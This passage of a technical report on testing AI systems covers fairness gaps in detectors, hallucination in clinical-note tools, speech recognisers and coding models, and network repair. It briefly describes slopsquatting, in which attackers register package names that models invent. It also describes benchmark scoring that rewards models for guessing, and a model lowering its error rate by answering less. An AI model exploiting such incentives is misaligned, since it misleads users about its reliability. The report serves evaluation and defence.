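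Comparing the error rates of real groups avoids these problems but covers only the groups that someone thought to compare. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) automates part of this work for pedestrian detection. Its method cuts each pedestrian out of the image and labels attributes such as skin tone using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. It then searches for attributes and combinations of attributes for which the detector performs poorly. The search can find a combination nobody suspected, but people still choose the attributes in advance. It also leaves out pedestrians who occupy few pixels, and these may include many of the children that detectors miss.

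To look for a group of images that nobody has described, a tester can cluster the model's errors by the network's internal activity and look at the images in each cluster. Most images in one cluster might show people pushing bicycles, for example. Deciding what the images have in common takes human judgement, and people can see a pattern in almost any set of pictures.

Searching many groups also produces false alarms. Five attributes with four values each give 640 groups defined by three attributes. If the model were equally good on all of them, testing each at the usual 5% significance level would still flag about 32. The tester therefore has to confirm each flagged group on new data.

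### Corrections and their costs

The most direct way to correct for a missing group is to collect new data. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, changes to a chest X-ray dataset reduced the bias in missed disease by 33.3% and the bias in false alarms by 68.7% for patients who were both Black and on Medicaid, compared with White patients. The bias in the detection rate fell by only 14.4%, although the detection rate and the miss rate always add up to 100%. The size of the improvement depends on how the gap is expressed, so a developer should ask for the rates themselves.

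New data can also introduce an accidental cue. If the extra X-rays come from a hospital that treats sicker patients, the network may learn to recognise the hospital, as happened in the pneumonia study. The developer can reduce this risk by taking both healthy and sick patients from every site, with a similar ratio at each.

If the labels are at fault, the developer has to correct them or choose a different quantity to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one model to predict total cost and another to predict the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7% under the second. The second model was somewhat worse at predicting cost, as the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first. Human review did much less to correct the bias. Doctors made the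 final enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

Training methods are a poor substitute for correct labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested several corrections on models that outline parts of a picture and had learned from biased labels to draw some outlines too small. On face images with the strongest bias, three common types of correction left a gap of about 12 percentage points in outline accuracy, roughly the same as with no correction. Only one method reduced the gap consistently. The presence and direction of the bias were also much clearer with correct labels, so a small set of carefully checked labels is worth paying for even if relabelling everything is too expensive.

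Reweighting uses the existing data but counts cases from a small group more heavily. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a weight of 19 gives it as much influence as all the other cases combined. This takes almost no extra work, but 50 images counted 19 times have less variety than 950 different ones, and the network may memorise the 50.

Training for the worst group goes further. Ordinary training lowers the average cost over all cases, whereas this method minimises

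max over groups g of L_g,

where L_g is the average cost in group g. In practice, the program keeps shifting weight to whichever group is doing worst at that moment. The results are mixed. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* found that no method did better for the worst-served group than ordinary training on balanced data. Yang and colleagues found that this method and another could close a 20-point gap between age groups in missed cases of an enlarged heart, with similar overall performance. The two findings are compatible, because a gap can close without much improvement for the worst-served group.

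The other method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal activity, and trains the first network to prevent this. Despite the name, it doesn't involve crafted perturbations. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* combined it with balanced sampling in a pneumonia detector. The excess of false alarms among women shrank, but the detection rate improved more for men, so the gap in missed disease grew. That may be a bad trade-off for a tool that ranks urgent cases.

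Developers can also keep the model unchanged and use a different cut-off for each group. This can equalise the rate of missed disease precisely, but false-alarm rates will then differ between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several other drawbacks. The software needs each patient's group as an input, self-reported race has no sharp boundaries, and the number of cut-offs multiplies with every attribute. Their categories for sex, age, race and insurance would make 180 combinations. At 720 labelled cases per combination, the developer would need about 130,000 cases. Equalising both kinds of error may also require the software to make random mistakes for one group.

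Group-specific cut-offs won't work for the road camera, because the software would have to detect a child before it could apply the cut-off for children. The developer could accept less certain detections for all small shapes, but the car would then brake more often for things that aren't there. Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images, since the detectors did better by day and had smaller gaps between groups. They did not test this, and brightening can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

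Correcting the images themselves has had modest effects in medicine. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) applied bias corrections while a computer turned raw scanner data into images. The better of two methods reduced bias between the sexes by a median of 16.5%, with a small loss of performance. The effect varied with the disease and the patient attribute.

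### Whether a correction holds at a new site

A model that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of a tool that works equally well for boys and girls in a children's hospital. A general hospital that adopts the tool can't assume it will work equally well for men and women, because it hasn't been tested on them.

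Yang and colleagues took 3,456 models trained on the Boston X-rays with six training methods and ran them on X-rays from five other collections in the US, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed better overall in Boston generally did better elsewhere too, but models that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in 3 more the relation between the gaps was positive but weak.

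In one of their examples, a model trained on Stanford data gave false "no finding" results about equally often to men and women, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston data, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points (0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8). Testing at Stanford could not have revealed this change.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap between patient groups at the original site was therefore not the best strategy. Models whose internal activity revealed the least about a patient's group had smaller gaps at new sites on average, and adversarial debiasing did best among the training methods. Removing group information is not always appropriate, because sex or age is sometimes a real cause of disease. A breast-cancer model, for example, would perform worse if it ignored sex.

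There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether bias corrections last when a system is used in a new setting. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* judges, from a review of the literature rather than a new experiment, that success on a developer's own test data doesn't establish that a correction will last when the hospital, patients, disease rates or equipment change. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* adds a theoretical reason for caution. The same training data are always compatible with different causal explanations, and a correction that is right under one can be wrong under another. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) found that a correction's success depends on how the new setting differs, and that real differences are often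 more complicated than researchers assume.

A hospital that wants to use the X-ray tool should therefore have radiologists label some of its own images and check the miss rate in each important group. For a rare emergency such as a collapsed lung, one hospital may take years to collect enough cases from a small group, so several hospitals may have to pool their results.

### Equality by making one group worse off

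*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that standard methods for reducing performance gaps between groups often work partly by making performance worse for the better-served group, which the paper calls levelling down. For example, if a tool misses 10% of collapsed lungs in men and 20% in women, raising the figure for men to 20% makes the rates equal without helping either group.

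Experiments support this objection. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* found that enforcing equality between groups reduced the model's performance for every group, including those it was meant to help. Reporting only the gap between groups before and after a correction would make this look like progress. Developers should instead publish the miss rate for each group. Setting a maximum miss rate for every group removes the incentive to make any of them worse off.

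Some people inevitably lose out, though, when a system distributes something scarce. A camera can become better at detecting children without missing more adults, but an X-ray tool that moves one patient up the queue moves others down. The care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also had limited places, so enrolling sicker Black patients meant leaving out healthier White ones. Those patients lost places to people who needed them more, whereas deliberately setting a tool to miss a man's collapsed lung harms him without helping anyone else.

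## Measuring and reducing hallucination

A program that writes a clinical note can make several kinds of error in any sentence. Suppose a patient says that she is allergic to penicillin. The draft may describe a chest examination that never took place (invention), state that she has no allergies (contradiction of the source), or leave the allergy out (omission).

Testers have to count omissions as well as hallucinations, because a tool that writes very little will invent little but omit a lot. An omission is not itself a hallucination, since it adds nothing false to the note. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test with simulated medication histories, the software recorded a patient's prawn allergy as no known allergy. That may be worse than a blank, which might prompt the next clinician to ask.

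Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because researchers define the term differently. *Beyond human ears* points out that some count only false facts, while others include inconsistencies and omissions. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

### Why models produce false statements

Training rewards a language model for giving high probability to text like its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a model that does this well should produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

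Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if a program accepts every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Let r be the share of statements it judges wrongly. When the same model writes freely, its error rate is

err ≥ 2r − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that would sound plausible, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is small too. If the training text never mentions the birthday, the model can only guess on the test. Then r is close to a half, and the error rate is close to 100%.

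Hallucination can be avoided, however. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because real text seldom consists of that answer. The bound describes a model after the first stage of training, when it has only learned to imitate text.

Gaps in the data make the problem worse, and Kalai and colleagues show how to estimate their size. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many others do not appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text or from a model poorly suited to the task. For example, in ten trials, the language model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A related model that spells the word out before answering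 found the correct number, one.

After the first stage, developers train the model further and judge it by its scores on standard tests. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and an error costs c points. A guess that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · c.

If errors carry no penalty, a guess that is right 20% of the time earns 0.2 points on average, which beats abstaining. If each error loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering improves the expected score only when the probability of being right is above t. By this formula, a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, although their text lists it as 2. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they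 examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit.

This proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but not how much of the hallucination in current models results from this incentive. Finding out would require training the same model under both scoring rules. Even without that experiment, the developer of a single product can base penalties on real harm. Kalai and colleagues consider such penalties impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the application, but the developer of a note-writing tool knows the application and can deduct far more points for an invented dose than for a blank.

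### Transcripts of silence

A note-writing tool usually uses a speech recogniser to turn the recording into a transcript, then a language model to turn the transcript into a note. Many studies of the first step concern Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022.

In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts, or roughly 130, contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In 38% of those, the invented text was harmful, for example because it described violence or made up associations. The rate of invented text was higher for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia, so people with the disorder are more likely to get false transcripts.

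The finding about pauses suggests a simple test. If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so a tester can count any text as a hallucination without labelling anything. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, often acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.88% for the same version on a different set of sounds (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). The choice of recordings can therefore more than double the result.

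Newer recognisers still have the problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which concerns whispered speech rather than OpenAI's program, tested four other recognisers on files that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, Funasr-ASR for 29.3%, and a version of Qwen2-Audio with extra training for 35.5%. These figures don't predict the error rate for a normal conversation, but the software gets this kind of input when a doctor listens to a patient's chest for a minute without speaking.

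Recognisers also mishear words. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors describe a Dutch-language system that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient reported no fun. A reader will spot these errors at once. An error is harder to spot when it looks like ordinary medical advice, such as the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which the same clinic found in a cardiology note after the patient had talked about earlier cancer treatment.

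### Drafted clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, isolated the second step by giving a language model written transcripts. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are dated, but the design is still worth following. In each of 18 experiments, the model drafted notes for 25 mock consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

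Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The reviewers classed 43% of these as fabrications and 30% as negations, which reversed what someone had said. They judged 84 to be major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. The paper emphasizes that a hallucination is more likely to be major than an omission is, though major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations.

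In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial note-drafting tool used with real patients at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real statements misplaced or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 2.5% of the drafts, a hallucination carried a risk of serious harm. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not planned, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

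GPT-4's rate of 1.47% can't be compared directly with the 11.5% from the Davis trial, because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of notes. The GPT-4 notes had about 29 sentences each, so if errors were independent, the share of notes with at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹, or 35%. That is higher than the Davis rate, but the difference may come from the method. The Davis doctors volunteered for the trial, rated their own notes, and relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit. Asgari and colleagues had two outsiders compare every sentence with a transcript, which should uncover more errors.

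Neither study accounts for sentences that the speech recogniser invented. A check against the transcript can't reveal them, because the note agrees with the transcript. The preprint by Asgari and colleagues also involves a commercial interest, since it lists all its authors as working at the company Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's own product.

Staff reports suggest that the errors are common in use. In the trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey said they had seen hallucinations, including drug allergies and blood-pressure readings that nobody had mentioned. Because this figure counts staff rather than notes, it will rise the longer staff use the tool.

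### Software packages that do not exist

Code written by a language model often requires packages, which are ready-made software that the developer installs from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If the model hallucinates a package name, the installation normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can collect names that models tend to hallucinate and publish malicious code under them. This attack is called slopsquatting. It matters for safety-relevant software because a developer may run the malicious code on the machine that builds the product.

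In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In April 2026, Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026).

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Answers with an invented package | Answers without usable code |
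|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest hallucination rate of the models over all questions, but the highest among usable answers. It declined or failed to produce code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. About 3.1% of its usable answers contained one, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model can therefore lower its overall rate by answering less often, without becoming more reliable when it does answer.

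The gap between open and commercial models has disappeared in this group, since DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model. The best rate has hardly changed from the 3.59% that GPT-4 Turbo reached in the 2024 study. That comparison is rough because the older study may have counted some correct names as invented, as Churilov's earlier versions did.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' products. By November 2026, after about six months, only 25 of 2,282 invented names had appeared in a registry, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

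### False structures in reconstructed images

Hallucination also affects images. To shorten an MRI scan, a hospital can take only some of the usual measurements and have a neural network calculate the picture. Let x be the true brightness values, A the rule that turns an image into measurements, and y = A·x the measurements. If there are fewer measurements than pixels, some patterns z have no effect on the measurements, which means that A·z = 0. Then

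A·(x + z) = A·x = y,

so the image with the extra pattern fits the data exactly as well as the true one. For example, if the scanner measures only the sum of two pixels and gets 10, the pixels could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. The network chooses whatever was common in its training images. It may draw a blood vessel where most people have one, or smooth away an unusual tumour. A program can force the picture to agree with the measurements, but no such check can reveal z.

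A developer can measure this failure with complete scans:

1. Take scans with all the measurements and discard three-quarters of the data by computer.
2. Have the network reconstruct each image from the remaining quarter.
3. Ask radiologists to mark every structure in both versions without knowing which is which.
4. Count separately the structures that appear only in the reconstruction and those that appear only in the complete scan.
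5. Add small artificial lesions to some scans before step 1, to see whether the network removes them.

The usual quality scores average over the whole image, so they are no substitute for review by radiologists. A false lesion of 5 by 5 pixels changes only 25 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, or 0.04%. If the radiologists find no false structure in 300 scans, the true rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. That result applies only to the scanner, body part and number of measurements tested.

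### A procedure for measuring the rate

The following procedure for clinical notes combines the strengths of the two studies.

1. Draw a random sample of drafts from real use, and keep the recordings with the patients' consent.
2. Split each draft into claims that can be true or false separately. "Continue metformin 500 mg twice a day" contains a drug, a dose, a frequency and the claim that the patient already takes it.
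3. Have two reviewers work independently and mark each claim as supported by the recording, contradicted by it, or absent from it.
4. Have them go through the recording in the other direction and list relevant facts that the draft leaves out.
5. Grade the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Asgari and colleagues use five levels, from minor to catastrophic, which depend on the severity of the injury and on whether it could affect one patient or several.
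6. Calculate how well the reviewers agreed, and only then let a senior clinician settle the differences.
7. Report errors per claim and per note, with the margin of error.

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when errors are rare. Suppose each reviewer flags 20 of 1,000 claims, and 10 of these are the same. They agree on 980 claims, or 98%, but two people who flagged 2% of claims at random would agree on 96.08%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

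κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49,

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 would be perfect, so 0.49 indicates that the instructions to the reviewers need work.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. If the reviewers work independently and all their flags are correct, the total number of errors is about 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. Together they found 30, so they missed about 10. The real number missed is probably higher, because an error that one reviewer overlooks is often hard for the other to see too.

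Omissions in generated notes should be judged against notes written by people. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions. Six doctors had written notes on the same cases by hand, and in 21 of 36 comparisons they left out the same item as the draft. Most of the omitted facts were probably not worth recording.

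The requirement set earlier for the note-writing tool allows an unsupported drug, dose or allergy in at most 1 of 1,000 signed notes. To show with 95% confidence that the tool meets this requirement, reviewers would have to check a sample of about 3,000 signed notes and find no such error.

### When a program does the judging

Checking 3,000 notes by hand is expensive, so developers want to automate it. Older programs score a text by how many words it shares with a reference text. Asgari and colleagues consider such scores unsuitable for medicine because they measure surface similarity. For example, "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

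Another language model can check whether the source supports each claim, but this judge makes errors too. Kalai and colleagues note that four of the ten benchmarks they examined use language models as graders, and that these graders may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer. A judge built on the same model that wrote the text may also accept that model's mistakes.

False alarms are an equally serious problem when hallucinations are rare. Let r be the true rate, s the share of hallucinations that the judge catches, and f the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports a rate of

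s·r + f·(1 − r).

If the true hallucination rate (r) is 1.5%, and the judge flags 80% of hallucinated claims (s) and 3% of the other claims (f), the reported rate is 4.2%. That is almost three times the true rate, and 71% of the flags are wrong. A developer can estimate s and f by having people label a sample of claims, then solve for r. But the answer is very sensitive to f. If f were 2%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of 2.8%. The sample therefore has to include many claims that the judge accepted, as well as those it flagged.

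Even a check by ordinary code can be wrong. Churilov first looked up package names in fixed lists from 2025 and later checked them against the live registries. The measured hallucination rate fell by about a fifth for every model. Most of the false alarms were correct import statements. Python code may import a package under a different name from the one in the registry. For example, the image library Pillow is imported as PIL.

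### Semantic entropy

Sometimes no source exists to check against, as when a clinician asks a model a general question about a drug. Semantic entropy uses the model's own consistency instead. A program asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. If ten answers fall into three meanings with 7, 2 and 1 answers, then

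H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when natural logarithms are used. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy H is 0. Grouping by meaning is essential, because "twice a day" and "every 12 hours" should count as one answer. A second model usually does the grouping, and its errors affect the result.

The method works best when the model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. That gives an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. The method works badly when the model repeats its mistakes. In the letter-counting test the model gave only two answers, both wrong, so the entropy can't have exceeded ln 2, or 0.69. If a model gives the same wrong dose ten times, the entropy is 0 and the method doesn't flag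 the error.

The program also has to leave some randomness in the choice of words. Asgari and colleagues set the randomness of GPT-4 to zero so that others could repeat their experiments. With that setting, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the entropy is close to zero whether or not the answer is true.

Checking clinical notes against the recording is better than using semantic entropy because it catches errors the model makes consistently and can reveal omissions. However, someone must keep the recording and search it.

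A third option is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the output will be a hallucination. Aparin and colleagues found that a linear classifier could detect Whisper's hallucinations from the part of the network that processes sound, and that its deeper layers gave the clearest signal. A probe needs only one run, whereas the entropy calculation above needs ten. But the developer needs labelled hallucinations to train it and access to the network's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. Aparin and colleagues used recordings without speech, and a probe trained on those may miss an invented sentence in the middle of a real conversation.

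### Giving the model sources and checking its output

A common remedy is retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in trusted documents and adds them to the model's prompt. This helps with gaps in the training data but can't guarantee that the model uses the passages correctly. In the GPT-4 experiments, the prompt contained the complete transcript, which was the ideal source, and the instructions in the published examples told the model to add nothing else. The model still produced 191 hallucinated sentences. Retrieval also fails if the documents are wrong. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* cites research in which models gave detailed responses to made-up clinical information in up to 82% of cases.

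Restricting the output format makes some errors impossible. A developer can require the model to fill in a form with fixed fields and to write "not mentioned" where the transcript lacks the information. Asgari and colleagues revised the instructions for such a form over several experiments. Major omissions in 25 notes fell from 61 to 0, while hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. The version with 61 omissions already used the form, and an early free-text version had only 24, so the form itself did not cause the improvement. The researchers seem to have tested each revision on the same 25 consultations, so error rates may be higher on new ones.

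Extra processing steps can increase hallucination. When the program first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, it produced 25 major hallucinations, while a version that wrote the note directly produced 4. But adding more models can help. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compared a single model with several cooperating models for advice on strokes. The hallucination rate fell from 33.6% with one model to 20.6% with several, which is still far too high for unsupervised use.

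Ordinary code can check anything that has a definite list of valid values. For example, a program can look up every package name in the registry before installing the package. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks names as the model writes them, so that the model can't complete an invalid one. Neither method protects against a name that an attacker has already registered. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a developer's own computer. Half of the names they classed as hallucinations existed in PyPI, as poor imitations of well-known projects. One was "pil". Code that uses the Pillow package correctly imports it as PIL, but a developer who installs "pil" gets a different package. Raj and Sahu therefore added a classifier that examines the name and the package's registry entry.

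*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of the phrases that Whisper hallucinates most often, so that a program can delete them from transcripts. The program will miss hallucinations that aren't on the list, and it may delete a phrase that someone really said. For notes, code could require every drug and dose to appear in the transcript. That would stop an invented dose, but it would miss an error found in the Davis trial, where the tool listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own.

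### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to produce nothing when the input doesn't support an answer. This works well for speech recognition on recordings without speech. The system in *Whisper-Aware LLM* learned to recognise uncertain signals and produced text for 4.5% of the files containing only noise, compared with at least 25.2% for the other systems tested. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that extra training reduced Whisper's hallucinations on recordings without speech by more than 80% without making it worse at recognising speech.

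Aparin and colleagues got a similar effect without retraining, by shifting the network's internal activity while it runs. The hallucination rate of large-v3, measured as the share of silent recordings for which it produced text, fell from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. Because the remaining rate is still high, a tool that uses this method also needs a separate detector for silence.

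The evidence that training reduces hallucination is less clear for language models. Kalai and colleagues cite several training methods that reduced hallucinations, but also a study in which training on new facts first lowered the rate and later raised it. Spracklen and colleagues have trained models to stop inventing packages by using the registry to label names as valid or invalid. If an attacker registers an invented name before this labelling, the training treats it as valid.

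A developer should report how often the model answers as well as how often its answers are wrong, because missing answers can also lead to errors. For example, if a note-writing tool leaves the dose blank in 30% of notes, doctors may fill in the gaps from memory and make mistakes.

### Reviewers who accept fluent text

The last safeguard is usually a person who reads and signs the draft. Biro and colleagues tested this safeguard in 2025 with 20 primary-care doctors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by the medical information service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not deal with the errors adequately.

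For the note-writing tool, this would be far from enough. In the Davis trial, about 25 of every 1,000 drafts contained a hallucination with a risk of serious harm. To reduce that to 1 in 1,000 signed notes, doctors would have to catch 24 of those 25. If 65% to 75% of the errors got past them, as in the experiment with messages, 16 to 19 would remain. Doctors may be more careful with notes about patients they have just seen, but they would have to catch 96% of these errors instead of 25% to 35%.

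More experienced doctors seem better at catching hallucinations. In the emergency-department audit, one draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who used the draft removed the claim, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This is weak evidence because it comes from one error and six doctors.

Errors are harder to spot in fluent text because it looks finished, and omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page points to them. Thorough checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which concluded that correcting AI-drafted replies may take longer than writing them. If a hospital buys such a tool to save time, its doctors therefore have a reason to check less.

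Records of edits can show whether doctors are still reading the drafts. In Davis, doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors. A doctor may have read an unchanged note and found it correct, and not every edit corrects an error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that doctors often fix names, doses and test details, but also rearrange and shorten text.

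A more direct measure is to plant known errors in a few drafts and count how many the doctors correct. A second program stops the planted errors from reaching a patient's record. If doctors correct 45 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The tool can also make checking faster by linking each drug and dose to the moment in the recording where someone mentioned it. Doctors can then check any dose without a link first.

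## Repairing a trained network

Testing gives a developer a list of failures, such as 200 images in which the road camera missed pedestrians at dusk. Model repair means changing the trained network to handle these cases correctly, either by training it further or by editing its weights directly. Which method is likely to work depends on why the network fails.

### Finding the cause

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) sorts repair methods by the cause of failure they assume. Some assume a flaw in the training data or the training process, and adjust all the weights through further training. Others assume a badly learned layer or a few faulty neurons, and change only those parts. The assumed cause may be wrong, so the developer should investigate before choosing a method.

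The first thing to rule out is the surrounding software, which made Waymo's cars drive past school buses they had detected. If the network itself is at fault, a few cheap checks help to narrow down the cause:

- Count the dusk pedestrians in the training data and check their labels. If there are few, or many have the wrong label, the data are the likely cause.
- Run the network on the dusk images it trained on. If it misses many of those too, although their labels are right, the training process failed to learn from them.
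- Run earlier saved versions of the network on the failures. *NeuRecover* (2022) presents a method that looks for a point in the training history when the network still got a failing example right. If there is one, later training probably damaged particular weights, and comparing the two versions can help to find them.

The camera may also have recorded too little light to show the pedestrian at all, in which case no change to the network will help.

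### Adversarial training

If the failures come from crafted perturbations, the usual repair is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average cost L(θ, x, y) over the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst cost that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ].

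The program works on both parts of this formula in turn:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Calculate the cost of the altered images with their original labels, and shift the weights to reduce it.
4. Take the next batch and calculate new attacks, because the weights have changed.

PGD finds a damaging change but not necessarily the worst one, so the result comes without a proof.

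Step 2 is slow because a ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to the one that ordinary training needs for each batch. A network that normally trains in two days would need about three weeks. A one-step attack only doubles the training time, but the network may learn to resist that attack and still be vulnerable to stronger ones.

A linear model shows why robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. If an attacker can shift every feature by ε, a feature helps the model under attack only if it typically favors the correct class by more than ε. Suppose one strong feature is right 95% of the time, and adding a thousand weak features, each favoring the correct class by less than ε, would raise accuracy to 99%. A robust model has to ignore the weak features because the attacker can reverse them all, so its accuracy stays at 95%.

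The loss in practice was 8.5 percentage points in Bunzel's comparison of ImageNet models. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of adversarial training called ARLS on a CIFAR-10 network. Ordinary accuracy fell from 87.9% to between 84.1% and 85.6%, depending on the attack used. Accuracy under PGD rose from 7% or less to 35.2%, but it reached only 13.2% under one of AutoAttack's components.

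The training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in step 2. A developer worried about stickers should therefore train with attacks that alter a patch of the sign rather than with faint noise over the whole image.

### Retraining on the failures

A program can produce as many crafted perturbations as the developer wants, but natural failures are scarce, and 200 images are too few to retrain a large network. The three methods below start from a list of natural failures and find or make more images like them. The steps follow the descriptions by You and colleagues.

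HUDD selects real images that resemble the failures:

1. Collect the images that the network gets wrong.
2. For each one, calculate a heatmap of the network's internal activity, showing which parts contributed most to the answer.
3. Group the images with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that each group has its own cause.
4. Pick representative images from each group.
5. Search a separate collection for images similar to these, and retrain the network with them.

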